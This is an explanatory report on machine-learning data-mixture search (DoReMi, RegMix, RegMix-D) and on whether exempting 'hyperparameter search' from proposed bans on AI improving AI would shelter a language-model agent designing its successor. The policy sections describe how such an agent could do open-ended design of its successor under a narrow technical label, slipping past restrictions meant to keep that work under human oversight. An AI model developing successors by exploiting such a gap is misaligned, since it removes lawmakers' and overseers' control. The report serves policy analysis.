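# Would an exemption for hyperparameter-style search shelter AI design of successor models?

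## What is being searched, and what would an exemption exempt it from?

Hyperparameter-style search is a way of choosing the settings for training a machine-learning model. An engineer lists the settings, gives each a range and picks a score, and a program then tries combinations and keeps the one that scores best. Developers of large language models use it, among other things, to decide how much web text, code and other material should go into a training run. They commonly test the combinations on models far smaller than the one they plan to build.

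Several proposals from 2026 would ban or slow the use of AI systems to build better ones. They could cover using a small model to choose a large model's training data, since that appears to be one AI system improving another. Lawmakers could exempt this practice, but an exemption for "hyperparameter search" might also cover a language-model agent that designs most of its successor's training. A successor here is a later and usually more capable model that an existing AI system helps to design.

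### Pretraining, data mixtures and training recipes

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its basic abilities come from pretraining, the first stage of building it. The network processes text from a huge corpus and predicts each next fragment, and after every batch an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which is the average error of those predictions. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests.

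The corpus comes from many sources, such as web pages, code repositories, books and encyclopedias. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), defines a data mixture as a list of non-negative shares, one for each source, that sum to one. Each share is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that source. With 0.6 on web text, 0.3 on code and 0.1 on books, about six pieces in ten come from the web, however large the three collections are. A small collection with a large share therefore repeats many times during the run, and the model may memorize it. Mixing is coarser than filtering, which removes individual documents of poor quality, and developers often do both.

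Many mixtures come from a simple rule. Proportional sampling gives each source a share that matches its size, and uniform sampling gives every source the same share. An adjustable number, the temperature T, produces mixtures between the two. Each proportional share is raised to the power 1/T, and the shares are then rescaled to sum to one. If a corpus is 90% English and 10% Swahili, T = 1 leaves the shares alone, T = 2 turns them into 75% and 25%, and a very large T brings them close to half and half. T runs from 1.43 to 3.33 among the multilingual models that Chen and colleagues tabulate. Such rules take almost no compute and remain hard to beat by much, although a good deal of recent work reports mixtures that do better.

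The data mixture is one entry in the training recipe, the full set of choices that define a training run. The recipe also includes the filters, the architecture (such as the number and width of the network's layers), the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights), the schedule for changing that rate, and the later training stages. Many of these entries are hyperparameters, which are settings that someone fixes before training, unlike the weights, which training adjusts.

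Training cannot simply adjust the weights and hyperparameters together. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a hyperparameter that sets the size of a penalty on large weights. The penalty is there to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training examples, but an algorithm free to lower the training error by any means would turn the penalty down as far as its range allowed, whatever the data. The developer therefore has to fix a value, train the model, measure its error on data it has not seen, and start again with another value, so each value tried requires its own training run.

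Hyperparameter search can make a simple model nearly as accurate as a complex one. In a 2015 experiment described in the monograph, researchers trained logistic regression, about the simplest classifier in use, to sort Amazon reviews of electronics into positive and negative. They searched over seven hyperparameters, including the strength of the penalty, whether to drop very common words, and how many neighbouring words to treat as a unit. The tuned classifier reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% for one convolutional neural network and 92.22% for a more elaborate one, which was then the state of the art. Franceschi and colleagues attribute part of this success to the researchers' decision to include the treatment of the text in the search. Others had fixed it in advance and tuned only the remaining hyperparameters.

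### Why nobody tries every option at full size

If a corpus has seven sources and each source's share can change in steps of 5%, choosing a mixture means dividing 20 equal portions among the seven sources. Each mixture can be represented as a row of 20 portions and six dividers, so the number of mixtures is the number of ways to place the dividers in 26 positions, which is 26 choose 6, or 230,230. This includes mixtures that leave out some sources, and 27,132 remain if every source must get at least one portion. With steps of 1%, there are about 1.7 billion mixtures if sources can be left out. Searching over ten candidate learning rates as well would multiply any of these counts by ten.

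To compare two mixtures directly, a developer would have to train the target model, the large model it is planning, once on each and compare the losses. Each test would require a full training run, and the developer wants to pay for only one. At one full-size run a day, 230,230 tests would take about 630 years. Testing even a shortlist of ten would multiply the training cost by ten.

Developers therefore train a small proxy model to predict which choices will suit the target model. Chen and colleagues describe the proxy as usually similar to the target in architecture, with far fewer weights. It can only approximate how the larger model would respond to a given mixture, so some error is unavoidable, and developers assume that the saved computation outweighs it. Methods such as DoReMi and RegMix use the proxy differently to choose a mixture, but all of them rely on that assumption.

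### AutoML and its three parts

AutoML, short for automated machine learning, is software that chooses hyperparameters, architectures or data steps by running and comparing trials. Such a search has a search space, the set of candidates it can propose; a search procedure, the program or model that decides which candidate to try next; and an objective, the score it uses to compare them. In the example above, the search space is the 230,230 mixtures, the objective is the loss on held-out text, and the search procedure could be any of several.

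Grid search is the oldest search method. The user lists a few values for every setting, and the program tries all the combinations. Franceschi and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1930s. Grid search is easy to write and to run in parallel, but the number of trials multiplies with each added setting. Seven settings with five values each require 78,125 trials.

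Random search draws candidates by chance, from a distribution that the user specifies, until the budget runs out. It often works better than a grid because the number of draws needed depends on how common good candidates are, not on the total number of candidates. Suppose that 1% of the mixtures in the example are good enough. The chance of hitting at least one of them in K draws is 1 − 0.99^K, which passes 95% at 299 draws. The same 299 draws would be enough for 1.7 billion mixtures if 1% of those were good. That many trials is manageable with a small proxy model, but at full size it would mean 299 full training runs. Good candidates also become rarer as more settings have to be right at the same time. If three settings matter and each must fall in the correct half of its range, one candidate in eight succeeds and 23 draws give the same 95% chance. With ten such settings, one candidate in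 1,024 succeeds and about 3,000 draws are needed.

Grid search and random search ignore earlier results when they pick the next candidate, but Bayesian optimization uses them. It fits a statistical model that takes little compute to run, called the surrogate, to the trials so far. For each untried candidate, the surrogate predicts a loss and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A formula combines the two, the program runs the candidate that scores best, and the result is used to update the surrogate. One common formula subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted loss and picks the lowest figure. Suppose the multiple is two, and the surrogate predicts a loss of 2.10 for mixture A, with an uncertainty of 0.01, and 2.15 for mixture B, with an uncertainty of 0.05. A scores 2.08 and B scores 2.05, so the program tries B, which has the worse predicted loss but might turn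 out much better. This method saves trials, but it runs them largely one after another, while grid and random search can run all of theirs at once.

DeepMind used Bayesian optimization on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The search adjusted the settings of AlphaGo's look-ahead procedure to maximize its win rate against a version with fixed baseline settings. According to Franceschi and colleagues, that rate rose from 50% to 66.5%. People chose which settings the search could change and what counted as winning, and a program chose the values.

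The search procedure can itself be a trained neural network. In 2017 Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to train one network to propose architectures for others, and their work opened the field of neural architecture search. *Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, 2024) defines AutoML as the idea that no part of the machine learning workflow, from framing the problem to maintaining the finished model, needs to depend on human involvement. It adds that the mainstream use of the term is much narrower, covering only model selection and hyperparameter tuning.

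### What a ban would catch, and what an exemption would let through

The proposed rules respond to worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little human work. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models that do this until federal safeguards exist. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is in committee in both houses of Congress, would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before powerful new models may help develop their successors.

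Read literally, a flat rule against AI improving AI would cover a good deal of ordinary engineering. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, includes the condition "No AIs improving AIs". Its drafters have explained that this applies only to "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimization, and not to code that people write. A hand-written grid search therefore falls outside the condition, but a proxy model does not, because an optimization algorithm found its weights and its results set the mix of training data for a larger model. The surrogate model in Bayesian optimization is harder to classify because it is also fitted, though to perhaps a few dozen numbers.

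Few people who worry about runaway AI have AutoML tools in mind. *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* (2023) gives a reason for treating them differently: AutoML performs a single step of improvement and then levels off, partly because the tuner is separate from the system it tunes. For example, a better data mixture improves the target model but leaves the search program unchanged. The paper also suggests that a language model with knowledge of machine learning and its own code might one day remove that separation and improve itself repeatedly.

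Exempting "hyperparameter search" would remove the oddity. Such an exemption is a drafting option under discussion, not existing law. Engineers already use the term and the clearest cases are harmless, but the term has no precise boundary. The contents of the search space are a design choice, as the review classifier showed, and can include whole architectures. Suppose a language model writes fifty different training programs, and a short script runs them all and keeps the one with the lowest loss. If the programs are numbered from 1 to 50, the program number is formally a hyperparameter, and the script is doing grid search over it. Yet the language model did nearly all the inventive work when it wrote the programs. That is open-ended design, in which the AI system itself can add new kinds of change, and it is much closer to what the proposed bans target.

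A critic of *A Narrow Path* objected that its condition would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The hyperparameter case shows how one rule could have either problem, depending on how a court or agency read a single word. IFP, a technology policy think tank, wants lawmakers to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and to set a threshold for each. That is harder than exempting a familiar technique by name, because the drafter has to define the risky activity.

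## How does a small model choose the training data for a large one?

Researchers still compare new methods for choosing a data mixture with DoReMi, from May 2023, and RegMix, from July 2024. DoReMi trains one proxy model for a long time and raises the shares of the sources on which the proxy is furthest behind. RegMix trains hundreds of tiny proxies on different mixtures, fits a formula to their results and uses it to rank untried mixtures. Both methods produce a share for each source, and the developer trains the target model on a corpus with those shares.

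Before 2023, developers mostly set each source's share of the training data by judgment or by testing. The Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, came with default shares that its makers had picked by rule of thumb. Google tuned the shares for its GLaM models on the tasks it wanted the models to do well. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, objected that this sort of tuning can require training thousands of models and may fit the mixture too closely to the chosen tasks. They wanted to find a mixture that would help on every source, without looking at any later task. As far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that a small language model's losses could be used to train a much larger one more efficiently.

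### How DoReMi sets the shares

DoReMi starts with a reference model. In the main experiment, this model had 280 million weights, against 8 billion for the target. Xie and colleagues trained it on the Pile's default mixture for 200,000 steps, the same number they planned for the target. They used it only to measure how hard each piece of text is for a model of its size.

DoReMi uses the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss on a text minus the reference model's loss on the same text. A large excess suggests that a model of this size can learn the text and that the proxy has not learned it yet. The proxy's loss alone would be a poor guide, because some text, such as a list of random serial numbers, keeps a high loss however long a model trains on it. Other text is so predictable that any model soon learns it, and extra training on either kind achieves little. Xie and colleagues also tried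 favouring the sources where the proxy had the highest loss and, separately, those where the reference model had the lowest loss. In both cases, a 280-million-weight model trained on the resulting mixture failed to beat the default mixture on any of the 22 sources.

The proxy is the same size as the reference model, but it trains under group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus, and a model can achieve that while remaining poor at a source that supplies 1% of the text. Group DRO concentrates on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss, so that the finished model should handle any mix of the groups. Oren and colleagues applied this kind of worst-case training to language models in 2019, and Sagawa and colleagues published the group DRO optimizer in 2020. Both teams wanted a robust model, but Xie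 and colleagues discarded theirs and kept the shares produced during training.

The proxy's training solves this problem:

min over θ, max over a: Σᵢ aᵢ × (Lᵢ(θ) − Rᵢ)

Here θ stands for the proxy's weights, aᵢ for the share of source i, Lᵢ(θ) for the proxy's average loss per token on that source, and Rᵢ for the reference model's average loss on it. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) The program updates the proxy's weights to make the sum smaller and the shares to make it larger. Because the shares sum to one, the sum is a weighted average of the excess losses, so it is largest when the entire mixture comes from the source with the largest excess loss. In practice the program moves the shares only a little way towards that maximum, then updates the proxy, then moves the shares again.

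Each round begins with a batch of text in which every source has an equal chance of appearing, whatever its current share. For each token the program subtracts the reference model's loss from the proxy's and replaces any negative difference with zero, because the optimizer requires non-negative numbers. The average of these clipped differences over a source's tokens is that source's excess loss, eᵢ. The program then updates every share:

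new aᵢ = (1 − c) × aᵢ exp(η eᵢ) / Σⱼ aⱼ exp(η eⱼ) + c / k

The number of sources is k. The step size η controls how fast the shares move, and Xie and colleagues set it to 1. The exponential multiplies a source's share by a larger factor when its excess loss is larger, and the division makes the shares sum to one. The smoothing constant c, which they set to 0.001, gives every source a tiny minimum share. Without it, a share that fell to zero would stay there, because the exponential can only multiply it.

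Suppose a corpus has only web text, code and books, so each share starts at one third, and the batch contains four tokens of web text. The proxy's losses on them are 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 4.0, and the reference model's are 2.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 3.5. The differences are 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Clipping turns the −0.5 into zero, and the average is 0.5. If the same arithmetic gives 0.2 for code and 0.1 for books, the exponentials of the three averages are 1.649, 1.221 and 1.105, which add up to 3.975. The starting shares are equal, so they cancel, and web text rises to 1.649/3.975, or 41.5%. Code falls to 30.7% and books to 27.8%. Smoothing changes each figure by less than 0.01 percentage points.

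The proxy next takes a training step in which web text counts for 41.5% of the loss. If the three excess losses stayed the same for ten rounds, that share would reach about 94%. Normally, though, the proxy's excess loss on web text should shrink because web text now has the most weight in its training, and the share should stop growing.

At the end of the run, the program averages each source's share over all the training steps and uses those averages as the mixture for the target model. Averaging matters because the shares change a lot during the run. In the runs on the Pile, some sources began with very high shares and lost them within the first 50,000 steps, after which the shares were fairly stable. Xie and colleagues concluded that a target with a much smaller training budget might need a very different mixture, and that a developer might be able to stop the search early and extrapolate.

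The target then trains in the ordinary way on text drawn according to the averaged shares, so it gets more text from sources with larger shares. This differs slightly from the proxy's training, which used equal amounts of text from every source and weighted the losses.

### What DoReMi gained

Xie and colleagues trained two models of 8 billion weights each for the same number of steps, one on the Pile's default mixture and one on DoReMi's. They tested both on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. The default model averaged 20.0% accuracy and the DoReMi model averaged 26.6%. The DoReMi model reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 of the 200,000 steps.

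In the new mixture, Pile-CC, the part of the Pile that comes from a general crawl of web pages, rose from 11% to 61% of the training text. Scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, and Wikipedia from 9.2% to 7.0%. Yet the target's loss fell on all 22 sources, including those that had lost most of their share, and it did better on a trivia task that draws on Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable sources need few examples, that very unpredictable ones are close to what an untrained model already predicts, and that what the model learned from the added web text carried over to other sources.

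The search required two small models, the reference and the proxy, which together took 8% of the computation of the target's training run. DoReMi's model needed 37.5% of that run to match the default model's accuracy, so on these figures, a developer who wanted only that accuracy could have had it for a total of 45.5% of the computation.

The gain of 6.5 points came from the best of four proxy sizes. With proxies of 70 million, 150 million and 1 billion weights, the same 8-billion-weight target gained 1.1, 2.5 and 2.3 points over the default mixture. The 1-billion-weight proxy also produced a very different mixture, with only 12% from Pile-CC and 33% from OpenWebText2, another collection of web pages. Xie and colleagues suspect that the group DRO optimizer works less well on larger proxies, and recommend a small one.

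The researchers also tested DoReMi on the eight data sources Google had used for GLaM, where its first mixture did no better than equal shares. They then trained a new reference model on that mixture and ran the search again. The second mixture performed as well as the one Google had tuned by hand, even though Google's tuning had used some of the same tasks as the test. Each extra round requires training another pair of small models.

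### How RegMix sets the shares

DoReMi's proxy trains for as many steps as the target model will, so longer target runs require longer searches. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) noted that Meta's Llama 3 had trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, and judged that a proxy run of that length would probably be too expensive and slow to be worthwhile. It also expressed concern about how different DoReMi's mixtures were with proxies of 280 million and 1 billion weights.

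RegMix relies on an assumption that Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. If mixture A gives a lower loss than mixture B in a tiny model that trains briefly, A should also give a lower loss in a large model that trains for much longer. The losses will be quite different at the two sizes, but only their order has to stay the same.

The first step is to pick data mixtures for the proxies to train on. Liu and colleagues used 17 of the Pile's sources, leaving out five that were no longer available because of copyright. They drew 512 mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose draws are lists of shares that sum to one. They centred it on each source's share of the tokens in the corpus and varied a second number, from 0.1 to 5, that sets how tightly the draws cluster around that centre. A source that holds 10% of the corpus has an average share of 10% across the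 draws at any setting, but the standard deviation is about 29 percentage points at 0.1 and about 12 at 5. The low settings give lopsided mixtures, with nearly everything from one or two sources, so the proxies cover extremes as well as moderate blends. Centring the draws on the corpus also means that a source with less than 1% of the tokens rarely gets a large share. A mixture that gave it one would be useless if there were not enough of that text to train the target model.

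Each of the 512 mixtures was then used to train a separate proxy on 1 billion tokens. The proxies had two layers and about 1 million weights each, not counting the vocabulary table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. The paper's settings, 50,432 tokens with 256 numbers each, imply a table of about 12.9 million numbers, so the proxies were larger than the usual description suggests. They were still far smaller than the target, which had 1 billion weights and trained on 25 billion tokens.

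When the proxies had finished, Liu and colleagues measured the loss of each one on held-out text from Pile-CC. This gave them 512 pairs, each with a mixture and a loss, and they fitted a regression model that predicts the loss from the mixture. They compared two kinds. Ridge regression is a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients:

predicted loss = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Each x is a source's share and each w is a fitted coefficient. Moving one percentage point from books to web text changes the prediction by the same amount in every mixture, so the formula cannot represent a case where code helps only when there is also plenty of web text.

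LightGBM, the other kind, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. One tree might check whether the web share is above 40%, then whether the share of patents is below 5%, and give a predicted loss for each combination of answers. Each later tree predicts the errors left by the trees before it, for 1,000 rounds. Because a tree can check several shares in sequence, LightGBM can pick up combinations of sources that a linear formula misses.

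The fitted model predicts a mixture's loss without training a proxy on it, and can do this for a million mixtures in less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor. RegMix generates a large set of untried mixtures, ranks them by predicted loss, and averages the 100 best to get the mixture for the target model. Liu and colleagues average them because any single prediction may be wrong.

The regression model resembles the surrogate in Bayesian optimization, except that RegMix draws all its trials at random before fitting the model, so all 512 proxies can train at the same time.

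### Checking the regression by rank

To test rank invariance, Liu and colleagues needed to compare the order that the regression predicted with the order that larger models actually produced. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n mixtures and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

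where d is the difference between a mixture's predicted rank and its actual rank. If the regression ranks five mixtures 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the real order is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, two of the differences are one place and the rest are zero. The squares add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Liu and colleagues fitted the regression models only to results from the 512 small proxies. They then tested them on 256 new mixtures with models of 1 million weights, on 256 with models of 60 million weights, and on 64 with models of 1 billion weights that trained on 25 times as many tokens. LightGBM's rank correlations were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97, and the linear formula's were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. So for this corpus and objective, LightGBM could use the results of tiny proxies to put 64 mixtures for a model a thousand times larger almost exactly in order. Liu and colleagues did not run the same test at 3 billion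 weights, because it would have meant training 64 more models on 50 billion tokens each.

Training each proxy on more than about 0.25 billion tokens made little difference to the rank correlation, while adding more proxies kept improving it. With the same total number of tokens, 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion each did better than 128 proxies trained on 0.8 billion each.

### What RegMix gained

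Liu and colleagues used the 64 models of 1 billion weights to judge the mixture that RegMix had chosen. They trained a 65th model on that mixture, and it had a lower loss on Pile-CC than any of the 64. It also scored higher on the 13 benchmarks that appear in both sets of results, averaging 49.0, against 47.9 for the best of the 64 and 43.7 for the worst.

Liu and colleagues then compared RegMix with other ways of setting the shares. Models trained with the Pile's default shares averaged 45.1 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 46.8 for DoReMi's published shares and 47.3 for RegMix's. Liu and colleagues had to rescale DoReMi's shares to fit the 17 available sources, and they acknowledge that this may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage. In 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, RegMix's mixture also beat the default shares on most tasks.

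A baseline that took much less compute came close to RegMix. Liu and colleagues trained one model only on Pile-CC, the Pile's web text, with no search, and it averaged 46.8, the same as DoReMi. RegMix's mixture was 87% Pile-CC. They also trained each model five times and tested it on nine benchmarks. The averages were 39.5 for the default shares, 41.1 for DoReMi, 41.2 for Pile-CC alone and 41.5 for RegMix, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Most of the improvement over the default shares therefore came from using far more web text, and a developer who had guessed that would have gained nearly as much without any proxies.

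The search may have filled the corpus with web pages partly because Liu and colleagues set it to lower the loss on web pages. They chose that objective because, across their 64 large models, loss on Pile-CC, the web-page source, tracked scores on later tasks better than loss on Wikipedia or any other source. To check that RegMix did more than pick training text of the same kind as the target, they removed Pile-CC from the training corpus and searched for the mixture of the other sources that gave the lowest loss on web pages. RegMix's mixture still beat the alternatives.

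Liu and colleagues estimate that the 512 proxies took about 3.5 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, which is nearly 2% of the computation needed for one target model with 1 billion weights and about a tenth of their estimate for DoReMi. The same proxies can be used for a larger target. A target with 7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens takes about 28 times as much computation, so the search would take less than 0.1% of that. These figures exclude the 64 large models that guided the choice of objective, although a later developer could rely on that finding without repeating the work.

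The search looks larger when measured in GPU time than in operations. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which extends RegMix, reports that one proxy takes about half an hour on a single H800, an Nvidia chip for AI training, so all 512 take about 256 GPU-hours. Training the target model, which has 1 billion weights, took 21.8 hours on eight GPUs, or about 174 GPU-hours. If those eight were the same kind of chip, the search used about one and a half times as much GPU time as the target's training run. A likely reason for the gap between the two measures is that the operation count ignores the vocabulary table. The estimate of 3.5 × 10^18 operations is close to what the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives for the 1 million other weights alone, but the proxy also has to score all 50,432 tokens in the vocabulary at every step. Very small models also tend to leave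 much of a large chip idle. The gap would matter to any rule that limited the computation used for search.

### Mixture experiments in statistics

Statisticians had studied this kind of experiment, called a mixture experiment, for decades before RegMix. In a mixture experiment the total is fixed, so using more of one ingredient means using less of another. A food company faces this constraint when it looks for the best-tasting drink of a given volume, as does a company dividing an advertising budget among television, print and the web. The standard models for mixture experiments go back to a 1958 paper by Henry Scheffé.

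In August 2026 Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, showed that RegMix has the same structure. The sources are the ingredients, each proxy is one test batch, and the loss is the taste score. Scheffé's second-order model predicts the score from the shares and from the products of pairs of shares:

predicted loss = Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The shares always sum to one, so a separate constant would add nothing and is left out. The coefficient bᵢⱼ measures how far the loss of a blend of two sources departs from a simple average of their losses. A negative value means the blend's loss is lower than that average.

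Mao and Du fitted this model to the published results of RegMix's 512 proxies. With 17 sources, it has 17 individual terms and 136 pairs. A penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero left all 17 individual terms and 63 of the pairs. The four strongest pairs each combine Pile-CC with one other source: arXiv papers, biomedical papers, court documents or code. The coefficient for Pile-CC with arXiv is −2.62. In a half-and-half blend, the product of the shares is 0.25, so the model predicts a loss about 0.66 lower than the average of its predictions for the two sources alone.

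The individual coefficients can be misleading when read alone. The most favourable is for a collection of emails from Enron, the failed energy company, but that collection is very small, so few of RegMix's random mixtures can have contained much of it. ArXiv papers look poor until the model accounts for their combination with web text. Mao and Du warn against treating these coefficients as forecasts of what a model would learn from one source on its own.

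The Scheffé model ranked the 64 large models about as well as LightGBM, with a rank correlation of 0.975 against 0.962 and overlapping confidence intervals. LightGBM was better at the two smaller sizes. The advantage of the older Scheffé model is that a person can read it and see which combinations of sources it scores highly, which is much harder with LightGBM's thousand trees.

Mao and Du also used the statistical literature to question RegMix's random draws. An experimenter who knows the form of the model can choose test batches that estimate its coefficients more precisely. For 512 proxies, their optimized design put most shares at exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, whereas RegMix had spread them out. In simulations, the optimized designs matched the original ranking performance with about 25% fewer proxies. Nobody has trained the proxies to confirm this, and the simulations assumed that the fitted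 Scheffé model was correct, which favours a design built for that model. Some of the mixtures might also be impractical, since small sources cannot supply half the data for a long training run.

The parallel shows legislators that most of the method is ordinary. A rule that banned RegMix because software used test results to pick a recipe would also cover much of product development in food and chemicals. RegMix differs in that its test batches are trained neural networks and its product is a larger neural network.

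### Changing the mixture during training

DoReMi and RegMix each choose one mixture for the whole run, but the best mixture may change during training. RegMix discards evidence about this because it uses only each proxy's final loss. RegMix-D, which Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the losses measured during each proxy's training.

The regression model predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the current step, mixture and loss. The 512 proxies, with five intervals each, provide 2,560 examples to fit it on. The target's run has six segments. Zhao and colleagues start the first with the Pile's default mixture, assuming no prior knowledge of the corpus. At each of the five switch points, the program samples 100,000 candidate mixtures, predicts the next loss for each, and averages the 128 with the lowest predicted loss to get the mixture for the next segment. The proxies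 train for 1,000 steps and the target for 25,000, so a switch at the proxies' step 200 becomes a switch at the target's step 5,000.

The program can do all this in advance or during the run. In the offline version, it writes out the whole schedule before the target starts and feeds each predicted loss into the next prediction, so errors can build up. In the online version, it uses the target's real loss, measured at each switch point. A large model has a lower loss than a small one at the same stage, so the program first converts the target's loss to the proxies' scale by multiplying it by the ratio of target size to proxy size, raised to the power 0.05. The target is 1,000 times larger than a proxy, and 1,000^0.05 is about 1.41, so a target loss of 2.0 becomes about 2.8. The regression queries add 0.37% to the target's training time.

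Zhao and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter target models on 25 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 13 benchmarks. The Pile's default mixture scored 44.8, DoReMi's 47.1 and RegMix's 47.4. The online version of RegMix-D scored 48.4, and 48.2 with only 128 proxies. The offline version scored slightly lower in both cases. RegMix keeps the share of web text (Pile-CC) at 87% throughout training, while RegMix-D's schedules vary it. The offline schedule cut it to 55.5% in one segment.

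A gain of one point over RegMix is modest, and each figure comes from a single training run. All 26 variations that Zhao and colleagues tried beat their RegMix baseline, which suggests that the gain does not depend on the exact settings. It is weaker evidence that the method itself is better than RegMix, because every variation was compared with the same baseline run, and an unlucky run would have made them all look good. They did not test RegMix-D against other recent methods that change the mixture during training, because those studies used different corpora and benchmarks.

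With DoReMi and RegMix, a person can look at the proposed shares before the expensive run begins. Online RegMix-D measures the target model while it trains and changes its data several times, without anyone needing to approve the new mixture. The regression model stays fixed during the run, and Zhao and colleagues set the times of the changes beforehand.

### What people fixed and what the software decided

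| | DoReMi | RegMix | RegMix-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The Pile's 22 | 17 of the 22 | The same 17 |
| Range | Any mixture, with a tiny minimum for each source | Random draws centred on the corpus's own shares | Random draws centred on the Pile's default shares |
| Objective | Excess loss on the worst source | Loss on web pages | Loss on web pages |
| Other settings that people chose | Reference mixture, proxy size, training length, step size, smoothing | Number and size of proxies, training length, type of regression, averaging of the best 100 | The same kinds of settings, plus the opening mixture and the times of the five changes |
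| Decided by software | 22 shares | 17 shares | Five successive sets of 17 shares |

In all three methods, software could change how much of each source the target trained on, but it could not add a source, rewrite a filter, alter the architecture or replace the objective. Each method produces a short list of numbers that an engineer can read in a minute, although the reasons for them may be hard to follow.

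People's choices had a large effect on what the software could find. Xie and colleagues saw smaller gains on GLaM's eight sources than on the Pile's 22, and think the smaller number of sources may explain it. Liu and colleagues tried RegMix on 100 sources, each a single website such as a newspaper's archive. They trained 1,000 proxies, and LightGBM's rank correlation was still 0.99 for models of 60 million weights. In both studies, people divided the text into sources by where it came from. Xie and colleagues suggest that a clustering program could divide it more finely, which would let software make a decision that people made in all three methods.

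## Do choices made on small models hold for large ones, and how much do they gain?

An exemption for hyperparameter-style search matters more if searches on small models can greatly change large ones. That depends first on whether the choices carry over. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a data mixture fitted on small proxy models has to transfer both from the mixtures the proxies tried to those they did not, and from the proxies' scale to the target's. Neither transfer is guaranteed outside the model sizes and corpora that a study sampled. RegMix made both transfers well for targets of 1 billion weights, but its score was loss on web text. Larger targets are a harder test, and so are skills such as mathematics that a tiny model barely acquires.

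### How small the proxy can be

DoReMi's gain in accuracy was largest with a 280-million-weight proxy model, the third of the four sizes that Xie and colleagues tried. Averaged over the Pile's 22 sources, the target model's loss was 1.64 with the default mixture, 1.40 with the mixture from the 280-million-weight proxy, and 1.52 to 1.54 with the mixtures from the other three. All four mixtures beat the default on every source. With a proxy of the wrong size, DoReMi therefore kept only about half of its improvement in loss.

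A proxy can be useful for choosing a data mixture even if it is a bad model. At 1 billion weights, DoReMi's proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources, averaging 2.02 against 1.87. Xie and colleagues then trained an ordinary 1-billion-weight model on the mixture found with this proxy. Its average loss was 1.83, it beat the default mixture on 19 of the 22 sources, and it reached the default's accuracy in less than half the steps. A likely reason is that the search only needs the proxy to show which sources are still worth more training.

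Using a proxy smaller than the target seems to reduce the speed-up. When the two were the same size, at four sizes from 280 million to 1 billion weights, the target reached the default's final accuracy four times faster on average. With a 280-million-weight proxy and the 8-billion-weight target, it did so 2.6 times faster. The comparison is rough because the targets also differ in size.

Later work disagrees about how small a proxy can be. *Olmix* (2026) describes the data-mixing framework behind Olmo 3, a family of fully open language models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and reports that proxies above about 15 million weights rank mixtures much as 1-billion-weight models do. In robotics, *ProMix* (2026) used a 15-million-weight proxy to set the shares of seven sources of training data, and the resulting mixture beat equal shares by 7.3% to 11.4% at three model sizes up to 7 billion weights.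 The search took 11 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for a search with the 7-billion-weight model.

By contrast, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), drawing on experience at Tencent in *FastMix*, advise caution with proxies below 500 million weights. On industrial data, they found that such small models often trained unstably and produced very noisy shares. The same happened with RegMix, so they blame model size rather than any particular search method. They add that models with different capacities benefit from different sources. The question remains unsettled, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) observes that few studies have examined when a proxy's results hold for a large target, although proxies are widely used.

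The best mixture also changes as models grow. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) estimates that larger models do best with more text that conveys knowledge and less mathematics and code, apparently because they can absorb more facts. A small proxy could therefore rank most mixtures correctly and still choose one slightly different from the best. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) corrects for this by fitting a formula to small runs and solving it for the larger scale. For a model with 700 million weights trained on 16 billion tokens, the mixture calculated for that scale beat the one calculated for 200 million weights and 8 billion tokens.

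### Mathematics, code and merged proxies

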